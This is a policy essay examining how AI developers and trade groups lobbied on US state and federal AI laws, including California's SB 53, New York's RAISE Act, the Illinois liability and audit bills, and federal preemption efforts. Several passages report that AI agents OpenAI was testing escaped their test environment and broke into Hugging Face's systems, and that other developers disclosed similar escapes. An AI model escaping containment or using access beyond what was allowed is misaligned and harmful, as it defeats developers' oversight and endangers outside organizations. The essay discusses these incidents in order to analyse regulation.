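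Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" (Anthropic). It also said that it would prefer federal rules but could not wait for Congress. Both positions are consistent with its 2024 letters. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

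Endorsing SB 53 required little of Anthropic. Amodei told KQED that what the bill required was "something that Anthropic actually already does", though he also thought it could go further. In an August 2024 letter, the company had set a higher standard, listing a hard incentive to make safety plans effective, such as stronger liability, as one of three essential parts of any good law. Without one, it warned, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 leaves that problem unsolved, and lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic was entitled to accept a partial improvement after the stronger bill had failed, but the law it endorsed lacked the hard incentive it had earlier called essential.

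In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so its proposal would have required nothing more of it. The European code is backed by a law with penalties, but the federal agreement was voluntary. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a legitimate aim, and the final bill partly met it by letting a state agency accept federal rules that are at least as strict. Politico reported that OpenAI and others apparently had input into the September amendments, but the committee listed OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. Meta waited until the bill had passed to call it a step in the right direction.

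The trade groups were less accommodating. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet moved to "oppose unless amended", a softer position than CalChamber took on SB 1047, and thanked legislators for their improvements. They wanted developers to be protected from responsibility for models that others had modified, to have more room to withhold trade secrets, and to get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. They also complained that the bill did not cover dangerous models from small developers, although legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to try to satisfy opponents. The working group had also criticized such thresholds. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

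### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its reporting deadline was stricter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days, and so were its fines, which could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

An earlier version also required outside audits, which legislators removed after industry opposition. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, the coalition led by a16z and Y Combinator, lobbied against the bill in the legislature and then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. Audits were only one of the bill's burdens, so the continued lobbying is only a weak failure of the cure test. Hochul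 signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The removal of audits in both states is better evidence of the associations' views than of every developer's. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that outside auditors were one good way to keep regulation adaptable, though it worried about how California's agencies would direct them. But Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, criticized the RAISE Act. OpenAI accepted audits in 2026, in both Adam's Law and Illinois's SB 315.

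### The same objections to both kinds of law

A close variation on the like-case test is to ask whether opponents raised the same objections against catastrophic-risk and present-harm bills.

| Objection | Catastrophic-risk bills | Present-harm bills |
|---|---|---|
| States should not each make their own rules | OpenAI and CalChamber, on SB 1047 | Consumer Technology Association, on Colorado's law |
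| Key terms are too vague | CalChamber, on "reasonable care" and "critical harms" in SB 1047 | xAI, on Colorado's law; CalChamber's coalition, on "excessively sycophantic" replies in SB 1119 |
| The bill demands an impossible guarantee | CalChamber, on SB 1047 | CCIA's coalition, on AB 1064 |
| Penalties or enforcement are excessive | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, on SB 53 | TechNet, on private lawsuits in SB 1119 |

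CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were consistent, since they opposed bills about bioweapons as well as bills about children. Their opposition to both also counts against the theory that developers promote catastrophic-risk law to distract legislators from present harm, because companies with that plan would have had little reason to oppose SB 1047.

But this consistency supports the merits reading less than it may seem to, because an association that dislikes every costly duty will also repeat its objections from one bill to the next. Opposition to SB 1047 also fits the selective-responsibility reading, since the bill contained duties that would expose a company to enforcement or damages. Support grew as these duties were reduced, from Anthropic alone among the large developers moving toward SB 1047 to OpenAI backing SB 53 and the RAISE Act by 2026.

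OpenAI's change of position is the hardest to reconcile with its stated principle. In 2024 it wrote that the federal government had to be the one to regulate frontier models because of national security, yet SB 53 is a state law about the same weapons risks. Lehane's later idea that states can build a national standard by copying one another explains how OpenAI could accept such laws, but Wiener and Anthropic had already argued in 2024 that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and OpenAI may have come to agree with them. It had also seen California replace a bill that imposed liability with one that did not, and it is unclear from its letters which change mattered more.

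### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The break-in triggered none of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had responded to opponents in 2025 by limiting some incident categories to actual harm.

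On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that evade their developer's own security controls.

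With this proposal, OpenAI asked for an enforceable duty that its own conduct had shown to be necessary and that would have applied to its next mistake. A company that simply resisted enforcement could have promised to do better without seeking a change in the law. But OpenAI gave up little by asking, because it was already rewriting its safety rules after a very public failure, and the duty would also bind rivals such as Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar escapes. OpenAI did not ask for liability to the organizations its models might attack, or for the audits that legislators had removed from SB 53. The proposal is modest evidence for the merits reading, and it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI kept pressing for the duty after public attention faded.

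California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). By calling the break-in a "warning shot", OpenAI has acknowledged that it was serious without accepting legal responsibility for it.

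The case will apply the courtroom test to OpenAI on catastrophic risk, as the Raines' case does on chatbot harm. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards were reasonable for the time, or that nobody could have predicted what the agents did, without contradicting its request to legislators. A claim that developers owe outsiders no duty of care while a model is still being tested would be much harder to reconcile with that request. OpenAI might also argue that legislators chose which incidents to regulate and left this one out. That may be a good legal defense, but OpenAI would be denying liability because of a gap that it asked California to close.

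## The 2026 Illinois bills on liability and audits

In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Four months later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill and backed another, which combined catastrophic-risk duties with duties to protect children from chatbots. Legislators enacted neither. They passed a third bill, which covered only catastrophic risk, and dealt with chatbots in a fourth. Of all the disputes, this one comes closest to testing whether a developer that accepts duties about catastrophes also accepts liability for present harm.

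### Immunity in return for a published framework

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The bill dealt with "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

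The Illinois bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, gave developers a way to avoid liability for catastrophic harm. Before releasing a model, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it. The protocol had to summarize how the company tested for critical harms, what thresholds and safeguards it used, and how it protected the model's weights. On release, the developer had to publish a report on the test results and its response to any risks. A developer that met these requirements would not be liable for a catastrophe unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

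A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had done both by August 2025, when it asked Governor Newsom to accept these steps as compliance with SB 53. SB 3444 also accepted compliance with another state's similar law. A developer that complied with SB 53, which creates no liability for a catastrophe, might therefore have gained immunity from such liability in Illinois.

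The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol and did not require any official to approve it. For each threshold, the company had to give only "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". Since a vague protocol is easier to follow, it would have been safer for a company that wanted immunity. Read literally, the bill required a developer to follow its protocol only until release, although parts of it, such as monitoring for misuse, matter only afterwards. Under the bill, a company could have defended itself with a framework that a plaintiff could otherwise cite as evidence of negligence.

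The immunity also applied only to large enough disasters. Families could sue a developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack that killed 90 people and did little property damage, but not if the attack killed 150.

### Why legal scholars called the standard low

Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because a plaintiff must usually show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose a developer's staff misread a test result and released a model that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent. A jury might well find that negligent but probably not reckless, so under SB 3444 the victims could recover nothing from the developer.

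Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that the bill was "setting the bar very low". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil was not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. Lior's comparison depends on courts treating frontier AI like other highly dangerous activities, which Calo thinks unlikely. But the criticism holds even if Calo is right, because SB 3444 required less of developers than ordinary negligence law does.

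The immunity would also have weakened a company's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example based on Shavell's model, the threat of lawsuits justified spending up to $100 million on prevention, which was already too little. Under SB 3444, lawsuits over careless harm would have had no chance of success, so the threat of them would have justified no spending. The only replacement for that threat would have been a protocol that the company wrote for itself.

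The best defense of the bill is that immunity might persuade companies to publish information that no Illinois law required. But California and New York had already required much the same disclosures, so Illinois would have given up its residents' legal claims for information it could mostly get anyway. The European route was stronger because a regulator backs the code. However, a developer could instead choose the federal route, under which an agency would evaluate its models but could not make the developer fix the problems it found.

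### OpenAI's support and its later account

A Senate subcommittee discussed SB 3444 at a hearing on April 9. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. The company testified in favor, and a spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

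In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she said, which some people took as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report that the company appeared to be backtracking.

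Some evidence supports Niedermeyer's account. OpenAI's statements to Wired and Fortune in April did not mention liability, and its main request in California the year before had been to align state rules with federal and European ones. But SB 3444 centered on the safe harbor. The bill made the protocol and the report conditions for immunity, and a developer that published neither would have broken no rule. A company that wanted only common standards could have asked for a bill that required them. OpenAI also did not disown the liability shield when it gave Fortune a statement for an article about the shield.

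The May statement is weaker evidence of principle because of its timing. By then Cunningham was leading a package of eight AI bills that did not include SB 3444, so OpenAI was disowning a provision that had little chance of passing. SB 3444 never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI most likely knew what the bill would do, was willing to accept the immunity, and gave it up once it became embarrassing. Internal drafts or emails with Cunningham's office could show otherwise.

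Anthropic does better on the test of whether a company acts against its own interest. It opposed the bill even though it had also signed the European code and so stood to gain the same immunity. Its opposition fits its 2024 proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes when their own safety protocols were poor. Anthropic gave up little, however, since experts told Fortune the bill was unlikely to pass, and opposing it put the company on the popular side of a public feud with OpenAI. The opposition is still fairly good evidence that Anthropic judged the bill on its merits, because a company that mainly wanted to avoid damages could have said nothing.

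### What SB 3261 required

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed on February 3. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 has the same title and official synopsis, and its text shows in detail how the proposal would have worked.

HB 4705 would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year, and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, it would also have prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

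The child-safety duties applied to companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were foreseeably likely to attract minors. These companies had to explain how they assessed and reduced the risk that their chatbots would cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. They also had to publish summaries of their assessments before adding a new model to a chatbot, and report a child's death or injury to the attorney general within 15 days.

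Fortune reported that developers would be "held liable" under SB 3261 if their models harmed a child. HB 4705 contained no such rule. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation for a chatbot company and $1 million for a large frontier developer. A company could be fined for ignoring its own plan or hiding an incident, but a child's injury was not a violation, and the bill gave families no new right to sue. Anthropic's support therefore shows that it accepted enforceable duties about present harm, but not liability for damages.

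Those duties might well have applied to Anthropic. Adam's Law exempts companies from most of its requirements if they keep minors out, whereas the test in HB 4705 was whether minors were likely to use the chatbot, regardless of its terms of service.

HB 4705 also had a drafting problem. It defined child-safety risks as only those arising from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot run by that developer. A companion service such as Character.AI, which does not train frontier models, could have met the revenue and user thresholds but had no risks under that definition to include in its plan.

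### What became of the child-safety provisions

Edly-Allen used SB 315, a placeholder bill from January 2025, instead of advancing SB 3261 itself. She filed SB 315's first AI text on May 11, 2026. Transformer described SB 315 as a continuation of SB 3261, but it also drew on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a catastrophic-risk bill that Edly-Allen had filed on the same day as SB 3261. SB 315 took SB 3312's title and also directs incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. SB 3312's synopsis does not mention children or audits, so the audits in SB 315 most likely came from SB 3261.

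The May 11 text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), contained no child-safety provisions. Edly-Allen had left them out of SB 315 from the start, so legislators never voted to remove them. Neither the bill's official history nor the press coverage of the package identifies anyone who asked her to leave them out, but a private request from a company would not normally appear in either.

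There is also an innocent explanation. The Democrats' package included a separate chatbot bill, SB 316, sponsored by Senator Laura Ellman, who had also co-sponsored SB 3261. Ellman had filed her own chatbot bill in February under the title that SB 316 later used. Edly-Allen therefore had little reason to keep a second, partly defective set of chatbot rules in her own bill.

Besides leaving out child safety, SB 315 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. HB 4705 would also have covered a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face might have been reportable under that wording, but probably would not be under SB 315's. If a company did lobby for a narrower bill, it got narrower requirements on catastrophic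 risk as well as on child safety.

### The audit law

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Illinois law's main addition is the outside audit, which legislators had dropped from both earlier laws.

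The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

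An auditor under this law checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The audit still makes a vague framework riskier to publish, because an outsider has to state in writing whether the company followed it.

Legislators softened the audit requirements in May. The first version would have started audits in January 2027 and let the attorney general read the reports with only the redactions required by federal law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, delayed the audits by a year and let companies withhold trade secrets from the attorney general too. It also strengthened the audits by adding the rules on auditors' competence and independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later date leaves time to build the expertise auditors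 will need.

OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315 by May 15, before this amendment. They may have known that changes were coming, but the version they publicly endorsed required earlier audits and gave the attorney general fuller access. OpenAI's endorsement of that stricter version is therefore better evidence for the merits reading than support for the final law would have been.

Private parties cannot sue under SB 315. The May 11 text already left enforcement to the attorney general alone, and the amendment explicitly ruled out a private right of action. But the law does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so victims of a catastrophe can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. OpenAI thus endorsed a law that requires a published framework but, unlike SB 3444, gives no immunity in return.

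### SB 316 and lawsuits over chatbots

SB 316 went further on liability than SB 3261 had. The version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, would let anyone who suffered actual damage from a violation sue under the state's consumer-fraud law and also bring other claims, including for product liability. Operators would need a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services, and would have to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material for minors. SB 316 did not include SB 3261's requirements for child-protection plans, published assessments or incident reports.

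| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 (from HB 4705) | SB 315 | SB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophes | Catastrophes and harm to children | Catastrophes | Harm from companion chatbots |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly, for large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| New right to sue | None | None | None | Yes, for actual damages |
| Effect on existing claims | Blocked unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Not addressed | Preserved | Preserved |
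| Outcome | Died in committee | Gave way to SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Passed the Senate; before a House committee in late May |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported | Supported | No known position |
| OpenAI | Supported, then disowned the safe harbor | No known position | Supported | No known position |

Before the Senate vote, legislators narrowed the bill's definition of a companion. An earlier draft covered any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, as California's SB 243 does. The later version covered only products designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and exempted bots designed mainly for business use. The later version also defined "product" as a "tangible object or goods", which would have given an online chatbot company's lawyers an obvious argument that the law did not apply.

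NetChoice opposed SB 316 before a House committee on May 27. It complained that the definition still covered business software and that enforcement by local prosecutors and private plaintiffs would make consistent compliance impossible (NetChoice, 2026). It also objected that the product liability clause would expose companies to "unlimited liability" for behavior nobody could foresee, but that clause only preserves claims that other laws allow. NetChoice could reply that calling a chatbot a product would push courts toward treating it as one. That concern would justify an amendment stating that the bill does not decide whether a chatbot is a product, but it is a weak reason to oppose preserving claims that people may already have.

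Another trade group went further in April, in response to a bill by Senator Rachel Ventura that would have defined AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told senators that imposing liability for the ideas AI produces would "undoubtedly violate the First Amendment", Cutinello reports. Character Technologies made essentially the same argument in the Garcia case. The association was at least open with legislators about its view of the law, but it can hardly also tell them that existing law protects chatbot users.

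### Where this leaves each company

Neither trade group's testimony shows what a particular developer wanted. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard on SB 315 lists no position for Google or Meta beyond a trade group's opposition, and no public stance for xAI.

*Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent a representative to testify for SB 315 on May 13, the day the same committee approved SB 316. Anthropic is not known to have supported SB 316, but that is only slight evidence of reluctance. It could have thought the bill did not cover Claude because Claude, as a general assistant, was not designed to simulate a relationship. It had also backed child-safety duties in April, when they were part of SB 3261. Anthropic passes the alternative test on duties toward children, but Illinois did not require it to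 take a position on paying damages to them.

OpenAI's first known endorsement of an Illinois catastrophic-risk bill that did not grant immunity came after the child-safety provisions had been removed. The selective-responsibility reading predicts that sequence, but OpenAI could also have been waiting for legislators to settle on one bill. Four months later, it supported Adam's Law in California, which lets families sue over harm to children. OpenAI has therefore gone further than Anthropic in publicly accepting a new right to sue for present harm, though Anthropic has the better record on liability for catastrophes.

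## Federal preemption and campaign spending

OpenAI explained its support for SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill, as a way to bring state rules into line with national standards. In Washington, developers and their allies use the same argument for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Conflicting state rules do impose costs. Congress could reduce those costs by replacing the state duties with one good set or by removing them. The merits reading is consistent with support for a single strong standard, but not with support for removing the duties without replacing them.

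### What fragmentation costs

Chatbot laws are the best evidence for the fragmentation argument. A search engine that also answers personal questions could meet California's definition of a chatbot but not Colorado's, so its operator needs separate legal advice for each state. In early 2026, legislators in most states were considering chatbot bills, any of which could have added another definition.

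Suppose a company spends $2 million to build a compliance program and $300,000 to adapt it to each version of the state rules. If 11 states each write their own version, the company spends $5.3 million. If those states settle on three versions, it spends $2.9 million. The larger sum is about 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but it could ruin a start-up. These figures are invented, but they show why small companies have more reason to complain than frontier developers, and why it matters whether states copy one another.

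Bill counts exaggerate the problem. OpenAI's figure of 1,000 pending state bills included many that would never pass, and companies have to comply only with those that become law. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws. Only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws based on the main catastrophic-risk template, and those laws exempt small developers from their heaviest duties.

Many of the differences are also matters of degree. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York's RAISE Act required when legislators passed it, also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Companies face a conflict only when one state forbids what another requires, and examples of that are harder to find. Duplicated audits are mostly a future cost, and the audits that Illinois and California will require check different things.

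Fragmentation is therefore a better objection to the many, varied chatbot laws than to three catastrophic-risk laws built on one template. A developer could reasonably accept state laws on catastrophic risk while asking for a national rule on chatbots, but it would still need to say what that rule should require.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology. A rejected job applicant could still have sued under ordinary civil-rights law, and a bereaved family could have sued for negligence. But the ban would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI discrimination law and California from enforcing the chatbot law it passed that autumn. Copyright law is federal, so the ban would not have affected it, but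 the ban would probably have blocked California's rule on disclosing training data.

The House did not replace the state duties with federal ones. Supporters had a partial excuse, because the Senate's budget procedure excludes most provisions that only regulate, which made it hard to add a national standard to the same bill. But a ten-year ban would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to write one later.

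In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that spared state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued that almost any costly child-safety law imposed such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

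Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. They had no AI products to sell, although they did have their own powers to protect. Others without a product, including Governor Polis of Colorado, had complained about a patchwork of state laws. The complaint about a patchwork therefore passes the independent-objector test, but preemption as a remedy does much worse.

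In an op-ed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the motives behind the moratorium understandable but the ban itself "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He objected that it would restrain state legislators without providing a national plan. The merits reading predicts this position, which Anthropic took even though the ban would also have spared the company from present-harm laws.

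OpenAI, Google and Meta supported preemption in 2025. In March, OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. This proposal fails the alternative test because it would have replaced binding state rules with cooperation that companies could withdraw.

Microsoft's position is less clear. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging senators to pass the ban. The same month, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, warned publicly that avoiding regulation would hold the field back. The lobbying is better evidence of what the company wanted, but the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources.

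### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. LawAI thought the attempt unlikely to succeed and noted that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Negotiators left preemption out of the final defense bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child-safety laws in place.

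The order treated discrimination differently. It criticized Colorado's law by name, claiming the law might force AI models to produce false results, and proposed no federal duty to replace it. Four months later, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the law.

The administration published its proposals for Congress in March 2026. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarizes them as protecting intellectual property and free speech, creating no new regulator, and preempting state AI laws. As a partial replacement for state rules on chatbots, the White House asked Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but it warned against vague content standards and open-ended liability. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child abuse. The White House also said it believed training AI on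 copyrighted material was lawful, but that the courts should decide.

It proposed nothing specific on discrimination by AI systems, but it did propose barring states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. That would put into law much of what a16z had argued about misuse. Depending on the wording, it might also weaken the liability that Colorado's replacement law preserves for developers of biased hiring software.

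### What later proposals offered in return

In June 2026, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and national age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Free-speech groups objected.

Unlike the moratorium, this was a real trade, but it was incomplete. The NO FAKES Act deals with unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, so it would not help a novelist whose book is in a training set. KOSA, as senators introduced it in 2025, applied mainly to social media, games, messaging and video services. It might not have covered a separate chatbot app, in which case parents would have lost state chatbot laws in exchange for a law that did not apply to those apps. None of the three measures dealt with biased hiring software. The House passed a bipartisan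 package on children's online safety that summer (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*), so some federal protection for children did not depend on such a bargain.

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). LawAI describes the draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a comprehensive frontier-safety bill, and says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

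The draft would have preempted only state laws on AI development, and it offered federal safety rules in exchange. This would have put catastrophic-risk laws such as SB 53 at greatest risk. Most state rules on how companies use hiring software or run chatbots would probably have survived, though California's training-data law might not have. The bill was therefore poorly suited to developers who mainly wanted to escape present-harm laws.

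Another proposal, Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the bill, calls it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. This concern matters for preemption because if Congress passed such waivers along with a ban on state laws, a company could escape the federal rules meant to replace those laws.

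By December 2026, what was politically feasible had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier-safety bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte, who had co-led the original version, was not formally on the new bill, though he and Trahan were still talking.

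The other two bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability might have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. All three bills focus on frontier risks, so state laws would remain the main rules on discrimination and chatbots.

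| Proposal | State laws on AI discrimination | State laws on chatbots | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | AI-specific laws blocked; general laws kept | AI-specific laws blocked; general laws kept | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Blocked in states that took the money | Child-safety laws kept unless unduly burdensome | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of funding | Child-safety laws exempt from the override it asked for | Left to Congress |
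| White House framework, March 2026 | Burdensome AI laws blocked; general laws kept | Burdensome AI laws blocked; general child-protection laws kept | Age checks and self-harm safeguards; nothing specific on discrimination |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Blocked | Blocked, with details still under negotiation | KOSA, NO FAKES Act and age verification |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Mostly kept, unless they regulate development | Mostly kept, unless they regulate development | Frontier-safety rules |
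| FRONTIER (revised), SAFE and MONITOR, late 2026 | Stronger laws kept | Stronger laws kept | Frontier-safety rules |

Companies' positions on the 2026 proposals are less well documented than their positions on the moratorium. The clearest exception is OpenAI's blueprint, which would write three states' catastrophic-risk laws into federal law before preempting state laws.

### Whether developers applied the argument evenly

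The like-case test applies to a developer that uses the patchwork argument against state laws on present harm but endorses state laws on catastrophic risk. Fewer developers do this than critics suggest.

OpenAI comes closest to being inconsistent. In 2025 it complained about state AI bills in general, and a year later it supported several state catastrophic-risk laws. But by then it had also supported Adam's Law (California's SB 1119), so it no longer used fragmentation as a reason to oppose present-harm laws as a group. Its blueprint could still fail the test, because the three laws it wants to copy require nothing about hiring software or companion chatbots. If Congress copied them and preempted every state AI law, families would lose Adam's Law without a federal replacement. If Congress preempted only state laws on frontier safety, OpenAI would pass. Lehane's statement that states should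 keep experimenting outside frontier safety, beginning with youth protection, suggests that OpenAI favors the narrower version.

Google's record is almost the opposite. It supported preemption in 2025, its trade groups opposed the catastrophic-risk bills, and it then backed chatbot bills in three states. The chatbot bills were similar, so a company worried about fragmentation could consistently support them. They also had milder enforcement than California's law, so the cost test explains Google's choices at least as well as the patchwork argument.

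Meta supported preemption, and its trade groups opposed both present-harm and catastrophic-risk state laws. That position is consistent, but a company that disliked all costly duties would take it too. Anthropic has the best record on this test. It endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 and opposed the moratorium. It later said it preferred a federal standard, but it is not known to have used the patchwork argument against a present-harm law. Microsoft's public record on state present-harm bills is too limited to judge.

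xAI has not endorsed the state catastrophic-risk laws, so it has not contradicted itself. But in its suit over Colorado's discrimination law it argued that a state may not regulate work done entirely elsewhere, and New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers outside New York. If xAI renews that argument against Colorado's replacement law and leaves the RAISE Act alone, it will look much more selective.

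### What the campaign groups bought

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped found, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

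AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

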